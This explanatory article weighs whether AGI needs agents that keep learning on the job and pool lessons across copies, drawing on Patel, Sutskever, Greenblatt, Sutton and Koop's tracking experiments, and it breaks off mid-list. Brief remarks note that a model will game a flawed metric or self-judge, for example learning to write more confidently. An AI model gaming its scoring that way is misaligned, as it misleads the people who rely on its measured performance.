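# Continuous learning and shared intelligence as routes to artificial general intelligence

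## Frozen models, learning agents and the claim in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Researchers disagree about what it would take to build it. Some think it requires agents that keep learning while they work and share what they learn with one another. Others expect that larger versions of today's systems, which can take in more text at once and keep good notes, will be enough.

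Today's systems are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images or computer code, and produce text in response. A model that can also act, by running a program or sending an email, is an agent. The argument over how such agents should learn became prominent in June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called their inability to learn on the job a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the problem might be easier than it looks. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, recounts the exchange.

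### Training, freezing and copying

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Meta pretrained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens.

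The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Early versions relied on human ratings of answers. The laboratories now put much of their effort into tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says the laboratories are currently betting that training on millions of such tasks across thousands of practice environments will produce general problem-solving skill.

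Then the developer freezes the weights and puts the model into service. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use. Many machines load the same weights, and each running instance is a copy. A user who praises or scolds one copy does not change its weights.

Developers have good reasons for working this way. Training a network on something new can wipe out earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt, as Transformer points out. Identical copies are also cheap to run. By Patel's rough estimate in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), a model like the Chinese DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware fully only when more than 2,400 streams of text draw on the same weights at once. One person with a private, fully retrained set of weights might need over a hundred times as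 much computation for the same output. Much of that extra computation would be avoided if the personal changes fitted into an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights added to a frozen model.

### Three fates of a correction

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match a supplier's invoices to payments. The agent reads 03/04 as 4 March. She tells it that this supplier writes the day first.

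At a minimum, the correction works until she closes the session. Her sentence enters the context window, the text a model can consider at once, and the agent gets the remaining dates right. This is in-context learning, which means improvement within a session from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed it on a large scale in 2020. Context windows have since grown much larger, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about two million tokens, or some 25 novels.

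In-context learning is fast, since one sentence from the bookkeeper was enough, but it takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. Its weights, at 16 bits each, come to about 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, roughly 35 million times less. Training therefore compresses its data heavily, while the context window holds its material almost verbatim. The correction has no effect after the session ends, so the next morning a fresh copy starts from the same weights and reads 03/04 as 4 March.

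The second possibility is that the agent saves a note. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, calls tools and tracks the state of the work. It can save a line such as "this supplier writes the day first" and put it back into the context window next time. Notes, files and databases that an agent writes and later reads back are its external memory. According to Transformer, the memory feature in Anthropic's Claude is one example, a database beside the model that the model can consult like an attached file. The bookkeeper no longer has to repeat herself, provided that the agent wrote the note, the harness finds it at the right moment and the model applies it.

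Finally, the correction can change the weights. The crudest method is to train the model on the transcript of the session, but that mostly teaches it to reproduce the transcript. Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Here the "teacher" and the "student" are the same model, but only the teacher has the whole session in its context window. The student attempts the work, and training pushes its token-by-token predictions towards those the teacher would have made. If this succeeds, the student reads the date correctly without a note in its context window.

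The developer could change the weights of only the bookkeeper's version or of the version that everyone uses. Changing everyone's version is an example of pooling, which means making what one copy has learned available to the others through weights, data or written records. A note in a shared folder would also pool the lesson. With either method, someone has to decide where the lesson applies, because another company's supplier may well write the month first.

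*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test for agents, covers all these cases with one formula. Slightly simplified, it is

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent has saved outside them, e for its experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. If the correction vanishes with the session, θ and s stay as they were. A note changes s alone. Training changes θ, and a system can do both.

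Continual learning, which some writers call continuous or lifelong learning, is learning that happens during use and lasts, without the loss of earlier abilities. On this definition, a change to s can qualify as well as a change to θ. Patel uses the term more narrowly, for weights that change as a result of deployment. The wider sense is more useful here because the narrow one would exclude an agent that improved only by keeping notes, however much it improved, and so would settle the dispute about notes by definition rather than by experiment.

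### Three claims, not one

People who propose continual learning and pooling as the route to AGI usually argue for them together. There are three separate claims in the package:

1. The persistence claim: AGI needs learning that lasts beyond a session.
2. The weights claim: that learning must change the weights.
3. The pooling claim: pooling across copies is what makes such agents general or superhuman.

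An agent with frozen weights and excellent notes might be enough for AGI, which would make the persistence claim true and the weights claim false. A single agent might reach AGI by retraining itself every night without exchanging anything with other copies, which would refute the pooling claim without refuting the other two. Or a thousand frozen copies might reach AGI by sharing one library of notes, which would also make the weights claim false.

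The persistence claim is appealing because it fits ordinary employment. Many employers say that a new hire takes six months or more to become worth the salary, and in that time the hire gains knowledge of one particular workplace. But Patel also gives the obvious reply, that the six months could fit into the context window. If one session can last as long as the job, the agent doesn't need to retain anything after the session ends. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further in a 2025 reply to Patel in his newsletter, Interconnects, arguing that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The persistence claim would be much weaker if agents that started every assignment with only the documents any newcomer receives matched experienced staff across many occupations. It would gain support if such agents kept falling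 short on work where people improve with practice, and if the gap persisted as models and context windows grew.

Patel supports the weights claim with a thought experiment in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner, who does the same. However many students take a turn, no set of notes will let the last one play well at the first attempt. The argument is persuasive for the saxophone but applies less clearly to bookkeeping, since offices run largely on written instructions and a pretrained model is already practised at reading them.

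The claim could be tested by giving two copies of the same model the same experience, stored as notes for one and trained into the weights of the other. Both would then be tested on new tasks and checked for lost abilities. A consistent advantage for the trained copy would support the claim, especially if better note-taking did not close the gap, while equal performance would count against it.

Scores for frozen agents cannot settle this by themselves. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. In October 2026 the CLE Team, which built the exam, tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights and with saved state carried from task to task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.67% of the 600 assignments and finished all five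 in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. But an agent that fails the first assignment forfeits the other four, so a low score may reflect work that was too hard from the start as much as a failure to learn. Because every system was frozen, the results also provide no comparison with retrained agents.

The pooling claim is the most ambitious of the three. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model could improve from its sessions with all its users, giving each of them an assistant with experience of work across the whole economy. No person could gain that much experience in a career, so pooling looks like a path to superhuman ability. It is more doubtful that generality depends on pooling, since people are general without direct access to one another's memories, though they do pool a great deal through schools and books.

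The claim would have good support if a group of agents that share what they learn outperformed an otherwise identical group that does not, on varied work and with the same total experience. A lone agent reaching human breadth would be evidence against it, as would sharing that helped only with the one task all the copies had in common. If merging the copies' weights damaged what they had learned separately, that would count against pooling through weights, but the copies could still share a library of notes.

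### How much turns on the word "AGI"

The working definition, an AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, does not specify whether work is counted in tasks or in whole jobs. Suppose a model answers any single legal question better than a senior partner but knows the firm's clients no better in its sixth month than on its first day. It has mastered the individual legal tasks but cannot do the partner's whole job. Patel uses the stricter standard of whole jobs done as competently as people do them, which makes the persistence claim easier to defend. A rival definition that includes the ability to learn new skills as people do comes close to making the claim true by stipulation. Two researchers can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a frozen model could be AGI.

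### Deployed models in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no leading laboratory had announced a general model whose weights update during use. Such a model could exist unannounced, since laboratories run models privately before release. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 until it shipped in June. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, but no laboratory had publicly shown a product that bears this out.

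The laboratories do offer external memory. *Continual Learning Exam* grades learning agents on five tiers, from those that follow fixed rules about what to retain to those that set their own research agenda. It places products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with signs of the second, where the agent itself chooses what to keep. Customers can also pay to adapt a model's behaviour, for example by training adapters for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. The customer has to set this up as a separate training job, and the model does not learn while it works.

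The closest thing to an exception is Tab, a model from the AI coding company Cursor. Tab suggests the next edit in a piece of code and learns from whether users accept it. Cursor reported that releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next training step took only 1.5 to 2 hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but this traffic trains only one narrow skill.

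By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the updated model for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

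These updates change the model's weights based on real use, and they pool the experience of many users. But they are batch updates to a specialised model. Composer's weights are frozen between releases, like those of any other model, and each step needs a very large batch because the signal is noisy. Our bookkeeper's remark about dates would have almost no effect as one reaction among billions of tokens.

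Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which builds general models, has acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. But SpaceXAI has not announced that Grok's own weights update from use. The start-up Engram says on its website that its models are "always training". In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Engram's Jessy Lin says the aim is to build the context of a particular job into the weights as deeply as pretraining builds in general knowledge.

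## The case that AGI must learn on the job

Engram's plan to build the context of a job into the weights is worthwhile only if notes cannot hold that context well enough. Patel's *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) makes the best-known argument that they cannot. He took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and restated it in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026).

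### What a worker picks up

Patel argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, look into their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, rather than because of their raw intelligence. His video editors became extremely good this way. They noticed what his audience liked and adjusted, and nobody had to design a training exercise for each part of their work.

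A frozen model starts afresh in each session. Patel spent more than 100 hours building tools on language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the new version, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

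Patel thinks notes will not solve this, because of the example of the saxophone students, who each read the last beginner's notes and then play for the first time. Much of a skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words, and a written summary loses that part. His example from programming is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which compresses a long session into a summary to free up room in its context window. Patel found that it would often then undo an improvement that had taken hard work to find, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

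He concludes that AIs that can only pass text files between sessions will not do whole jobs as well as people do. In December he described AGI as, roughly, the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He guessed that if progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

The step about notes is the weakest. The Claude Code example does not involve tacit skill, since the missing reason would have fitted into a sentence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests writing it as a comment in the code, where the agent will see it whenever it considers changing that line. He is not convinced by the saxophone example either. He points out that a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, any number of times, with up to millions of tokens of instructions and the ability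 to build tools. He is confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that makes a robot play almost perfectly. The skill would then be stored outside the weights, as code rather than prose. Patel's premise therefore fails wherever someone can turn a skill into a program or a set of worked examples. It holds up better for skills that nobody knows how to program, such as choosing the clip an audience will enjoy.

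Mowshowitz also questions the comparison with employees. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and in many other jobs a new hire loses the employer money for years. By comparison, 100 hours of tinkering is very little. A company might get a far better result if it invested as much in a model for one job as society invests in a person who does that job. This objection is partly fair, but a doctor who changes hospitals does not repeat medical school. Patel's argument is about the months after schooling, when a trained person adapts to a particular workplace.

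### The dilemma over pre-baked skills

By December 2025 Patel had added an argument based on how the laboratories spend their money. A supply chain of companies builds environments in which models practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel calls this "pre-baking". He argues that it is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they might one day use, and that if models will not soon learn that way, AGI is not near. So he finds it odd that some people who expect AGI within a few years are also enthusiastic about pre-baking.

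Patel illustrates the point with a conversation he had at dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel does not dispute that someone could train a classifier for the way this laboratory prepares its slides. But they would then have to train another for the laboratory's next small task, and a working day contains perhaps a hundred such tasks, which differ from day to day. The biologist is valuable because she can learn from a colleague's remark or her own mistakes and apply the lesson elsewhere, without separate training for each task.

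He makes a similar case about robotics. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough. But no available algorithm learns the way those operators do, so companies have to go into a thousand different homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Pre-baking has a simple economic defence, however, which is that teaching a skill once can be cheaper than having it learned again in every workplace. Suppose that training a skill in advance costs T, that learning it in one workplace costs L, and that n workplaces need it. Training in advance is cheaper when

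T < n × L

Even very expensive training is worthwhile for using a web browser, where n is in the millions, but n is only 1 for one laboratory's slides. Patel accepts the argument for browsers and other common tools, and he considers sharing knowledge across copies one of AGI's main advantages. But he says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, and AIs have no robust and efficient way to learn those. In terms of the inequality, L is still far too high for skills that nobody will find worth teaching in advance.

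The same inequality shows that Patel's dilemma is too strong. Better learners would lower L without bringing it to zero, so widely used skills would still be worth teaching in advance. A company that sells models this year has good reason to teach them Excel now, even if it expects a much better learner in two years. The laboratories may therefore be spending on such training only to serve their current customers, whereas Patel takes the spending as a sign that they privately expect models to go on generalising poorly.

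The other half of the dilemma, that AGI is not near without such learning, assumes what Patel set out to show, that AGI requires learning on the job. Someone who rejects that premise can agree that no human-like learner is close and still expect AGI soon. One reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued in a comment that practice in enough different environments might produce agents that can handle unfamiliar situations by working them out and taking notes, much as pretraining produced a general understanding of the world. A company's AIs might also learn as a group, by noticing that they lack a skill, building environments in which to practise it and retraining the model. Even if the model needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it, and the group might master a new job faster than a person.

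The commenter allows an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The biologist's slides present the same problem on a smaller scale, because one laboratory produces only so many. Patel's case is strongest for knowledge that is local, rare or quickly out of date.

### The comparison with expert systems

Patel drew on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared current AI training with the expert systems of the 1980s in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Programmers built those systems by writing specialists' knowledge into software as explicit rules. Today, Millidge argues, AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other specialists for large numbers of worked examples and train models to imitate them. They also commission pixel-perfect replicas of websites such as Airbnb for agents to practise on. Millidge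 took the models' need for so much help as a sign that they lack "the critical core of learning" an AGI must have, and he moved his estimate of when AGI will arrive somewhat later. Covering every human skill in this way would be slow and far too expensive.

Forecasters often credit better algorithms with any progress that extra computing power cannot explain. The comparison rests on Millidge's view that much of this progress comes from better data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although the two have practically the same architecture. Qwen3 was trained on more data, and that data was much closer to the tasks that people test. Millidge likens it to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. His view is a judgement from experience, and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old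 and new data, with the same amount of computation.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, later ran a study along these lines for the Dwarkesh Podcast site. The model designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to recent collections that use a trained classifier to select the most useful pages. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than design did, as Millidge had bet.

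But the details fit the comparison with expert systems less well. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) explains that the main gains came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Specialists' worked examples matter more in the later stages of training, which the study did not measure. The comparison may well be right about those stages, but nobody has yet tested it there.

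### Sutskever's eager student

Sutskever agrees with Patel about continual learning, but he reaches that view by questioning the usual idea of AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he argued that the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" had shaped everyone's thinking. People coined "AGI" in reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could only play chess. Pretraining then seemed to deliver AGI, since more pretraining made a model better at almost everything. Together, the two terms encouraged people to imagine a finished mind that could already do every job. By that standard, Sutskever says, a human is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to acquire it.

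He would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little but is a great student. One could become a programmer and another a doctor, and their release would include a period of trial and error. This makes continual learning part of the goal rather than a means to it, so his definition alone doesn't show that frozen models will fail at the work.

Sutskever's stronger argument concerns why people can learn from so little experience. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but that may be because humans evolved excellent vision and movement. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, yet people learn those quickly and reliably too. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. He suggests that part of this method is a robust inner sense of how well things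 are going, which lets a learner driver notice that she is driving badly before anyone tells her.

The inference is plausible but uncertain, because a recent skill can draw on old abilities. Mathematicians, for example, use language and spatial imagination, which are much older than algebra. Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them openly, so outsiders cannot judge them. He thought that current methods would improve for a while and then level off, and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

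### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with much of Patel's original essay, including the value of learning on the job. But in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he rejects the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from what people do. His best guess is that a person at work mostly notices when something has gone well or badly, sometimes because a colleague points it out, and that the brain then makes something like a reinforcement-learning update. He thinks a model could do the same, though not as well at present.

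One gap is in self-verification, the ability to judge one's own work. The judgement has to stay reliable even when the model trains against it, because training will exploit any flaw. For example, a model that rates confident prose as good prose will learn to write more confidently. The other gap is in sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example or attempt. People learn a lot from one mistake, partly because they work out what caused it. Greenblatt regards both gaps as differences of degree and says AIs are closing them.

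He compares amounts of computation to show how much sample efficiency matters. A human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and in mid-2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, equal to about 3,300 lifetimes. If AIs learned as much from each example as the best human learners, using about as much computation as a brain, the laboratories would already have enough hardware to produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. So if no such leap is coming, AIs must either learn less from each example than people do or use more computation per example.

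The estimate for the brain is uncertain. Spread over 30 years, 3 × 10²³ operations come to about 3 × 10¹⁴ per second, but Sutskever mentioned that neurons might compute more than most people think. If the true figure were 1,000 times higher, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal only about three lifetimes of human brain computation, and much of AI's apparent inefficiency would disappear. People would still learn far more from each example, but they would use more computation to do so.

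Within a single workplace, a large enough difference of degree has the same effect as a difference in kind, because a method that needs 1,000 corrections about one supplier's date format will never get them from one bookkeeper. Greenblatt's reply is more convincing where developers can make up for inefficiency with scale, by generating practice problems, using a lot of computation and deploying the result everywhere. He expects such methods to take AIs to a very high level while they remain less efficient learners than people. He also suspects that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have handled Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

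Greenblatt also doubts that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle in most kinds of work. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match what a person does in three hours of software engineering. Three hours is little time to get to know a workplace, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. Greenblatt's explanation is that they were often confused or bad at acting on their own. Those failures have since become much rarer in some areas than in others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later forecast that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided that the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It forecast 90% reliability only on those that take hours or days. The condition that results be easy to check fits Greenblatt's explanation,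 because a model that can rely on a test suite does not need to judge its own work well.

### Could frozen models invent the learner?

In June 2025, Patel put dates on his argument by naming two bets he would take at even odds. The first was that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The second was that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For instance, an AI video editor would understand his channel and preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

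Patel was cautious about agents doing taxes because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the result, and because no collection of recorded computer use compares to the text on the internet. Mowshowitz objected that most of the work breaks down into short, familiar steps that are easy to check. Patel also saw no obvious way to add on-the-job learning to language models, but he pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

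Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that he agreed with nearly everything except the 2032 date. He gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AIs are superhuman programmers, they will speed up AI research, so an advance that looks years away will arrive within months. In his scenario the change is gradual. Developers retrain the model on recent work weekly, then daily, and during 2027 more elegant methods replace this crude one.

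Patel dismissed this route in December 2025. People have failed for most of a century to find the algorithm for AGI, and he thought it highly implausible that a million automated researchers would find it if they lacked a child's learning abilities. The reader who commented on that essay replied that the researchers would not need those abilities, only enough skill at coding and analysing experiments to speed up the usual process. If continual learning was 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, the reader argued, they might achieve it in 1 to 3.

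Eleven months later, in November 2026, Patel came round to much the same view. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. AI's progress in mathematics had impressed him, especially the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. So had an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Patel now argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change improves training, which it can measure.

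Later that month he still said that missing learning abilities limit what the models can do at work, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he no longer infers from that weakness that AGI is far off. A frozen model that cannot do an ordinary job might still help to invent one that can. Several other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same weeks, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

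| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of end-to-end taxes by 2028 and of human-like learning on the job by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years |
| Patel | December 2025 | A first version of continual learning in 2026, and the human level perhaps 5 to 10 years after that |
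| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 |

The last forecast comes from a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Such estimates change quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

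The plan to automate the research depends on a way to measure progress. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that defining a good metric is most of the work of making AGI, because a model will find ways to game a bad one. Patel answered that good metrics exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game does test sample efficiency, and an automated researcher could run it thousands of times a day. An editor's sixth month in a job is much harder to score, because it takes six months to observe and the verdict is one employer's opinion. Automated research could close Patel's gap without measuring it directly if methods that learn games quickly also learn jobs quickly. Otherwise, the researchers will face the same slow and scanty feedback that made the problem hard.

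## The case that intelligence is learning from experience

Patel regards continual learning as the piece missing from a system that otherwise works. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks the field went wrong earlier, when it made training a separate phase. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview. He argues that people act and learn at the same time, and that researchers need the phrase "continual learning" only because they are used to learning that stops. Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, shares this view. David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, mostly agrees.

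Patel's September 2025 interview with Sutton began with the question of whether language models are a dead end. Patel gave his own answer the next month, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He sees no sharp line between imitating people and learning by reinforcement. In his view, pretraining on human text gives a model a good starting point that reinforcement learning can improve, much as fossil fuels gave civilisation the means to move to renewable energy.

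Sutton doubts that language models are a sound starting point. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model imitates patterns in human writing and cannot judge its own output without an external signal. In an example they borrow, a system that has learned the regularities of a traffic light correctly predicts green, yellow, red. If the light breaks, the system has nothing else to rely on, whereas an agent that has learned by acting can try something and see what happens.

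### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, their main premise, which says that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The hypothesis concerns only relative size, and concluding from it that learning must never stop takes several more steps.

An agent much smaller than its world cannot store the right response to every situation, so it has to treat many different situations alike. Any fixed way of grouping them will be wrong for some. But the agent is in only one part of the world at a time, and the next few moments usually resemble the last few. It can do better by devoting its limited capacity to the part it is in and adjusting when it moves on. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) requires any realistic test environment to be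 one in which the best possible agent of finite capacity never stops learning.

The argument fails without the premise about neighbouring moments. If situations arrived in random order, the recent past would not help an agent predict the near future, so the agent would gain nothing by adjusting to recent experience.

An obvious response is to build a bigger agent. Javed and Sutton reply that the world grows too, because the computing power that allows larger agents also makes the world more complex. A company that buys a better AI may find itself dealing with suppliers and competitors who have bought one as well. An economics paper, *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), shows what this reply needs in order to succeed. Let M be the number of memory states a decision-maker has, and N the number of states of the world it must tell apart. Suppose that N grows in proportion to a power of M:

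N ∝ M^h

If h is 1/2, a hundred times more memory comes with only ten times more states, so the memory available for each state grows tenfold. The paper calls this a small world, where a simple learner gets ever closer to ideal performance. If h is 2, ten times more memory comes with a hundred times more states, and the decision-maker is worse off despite its larger memory. The dividing line is h = 1. Nobody has measured h for the world AI systems work in, and it probably differs between kinds of work.

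Earlier formulations of the big world hypothesis cap an agent's capacity, which can be ad hoc. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* instead treats the agent as part of its environment, which constrains it however large it becomes. This establishes that the agent is always smaller than its world, but an agent far smaller than the universe can still have enough capacity for a task such as processing invoices.

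The rival view is that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on the same model of reality. Huh and colleagues named this the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* points out that if this hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation should work in the real world with no further learning.

### A learner that does better by never settling

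Engineers have long used systems that keep learning in environments that change. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver showed that tracking, which means continually adjusting to recent experience, can do better than converging on the single best solution even when the environment stays the same.

Their simplest example is the Black and White problem. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, her master's thesis, describes a version with twenty squares, ten black ones together and ten white ones together. At each step the agent either moves to a neighbouring square at random or looks at the colour of the square it is on. Before it looks, it must give a probability that it will see black. It does not know which square it is on, and its entire memory is one adjustable number, the weight w. Its prediction y is

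y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look it changes the weight by

w ← w + α(s − y)

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size α sets how strongly one look counts. The penalty, or loss, is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it then saw.

Half the squares are black, so the best fixed weight is 0, which means predicting 50% every time. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, on every look.

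A tracking agent with α = 4 starts at w = 0. It sees black, so w rises to 2 and its next prediction of black is 88%. It sees black again, at a loss of only 0.13, and the prediction rises to 92%. Then it crosses the border and sees white. Its loss is 2.56, far more than the fixed agent ever loses at once, but its prediction of black drops to 23%. Borders are rare, so the small losses on most looks more than make up for the occasional large one.

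Koop ran 30 trials of 200,000 steps at each of three rates of looking and measured the loss over the second half of each.

| Chance of looking at each step | Best step size α | Loss when tracking | Loss of best fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The advantage shrinks as looks become rarer, because the agent has more time to wander away from what it last saw. Very large step sizes did worse than the fixed prediction because they pushed the agent's prediction so strongly towards one colour that it needed many looks to reverse.

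The second experiment used Go on a 5 × 5 board. Both players judged positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging player first played 250,000 games against itself and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking player began each game with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 practice games from the position on the board. It never trained for more games in total than its opponent, yet it won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered single points, and 86.5% when they covered areas up to 3 × 3. In one position the converging player chose the centre, usually a strong place for a stone, while the tracking player had learned that in this game only a corner move would save its stones.

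The rules of Go did not change, so the benefit must have come from concentrating on the current game. But richer patterns widened the gap, when they should have narrowed it if a shortage of capacity were the whole explanation. Koop, who found this slightly surprising, suggests that single-point patterns may be too crude for even a tracking player to find the best moves.

### The era of experience

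Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turn this outlook into a programme for general-purpose agents. In what they call the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against themselves, but did not learn to solve open-ended, real-world problems. In the era of human data, language models became general by learning from people's writing. Silver and Sutton think this second approach is nearing its limit, because developers are using up the best human data and because that data does not contain new theorems and inventions. They want agents to learn from their own experience, which provides better data as the agents improve. AlphaProof, for instance, started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical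 Olympiad.

They expect agents to change in four ways:

- An agent will live in one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, and not in short conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for a year and learn which advice works.
- It will act on the world directly, by operating computers, instruments or robots, as well as through conversation.
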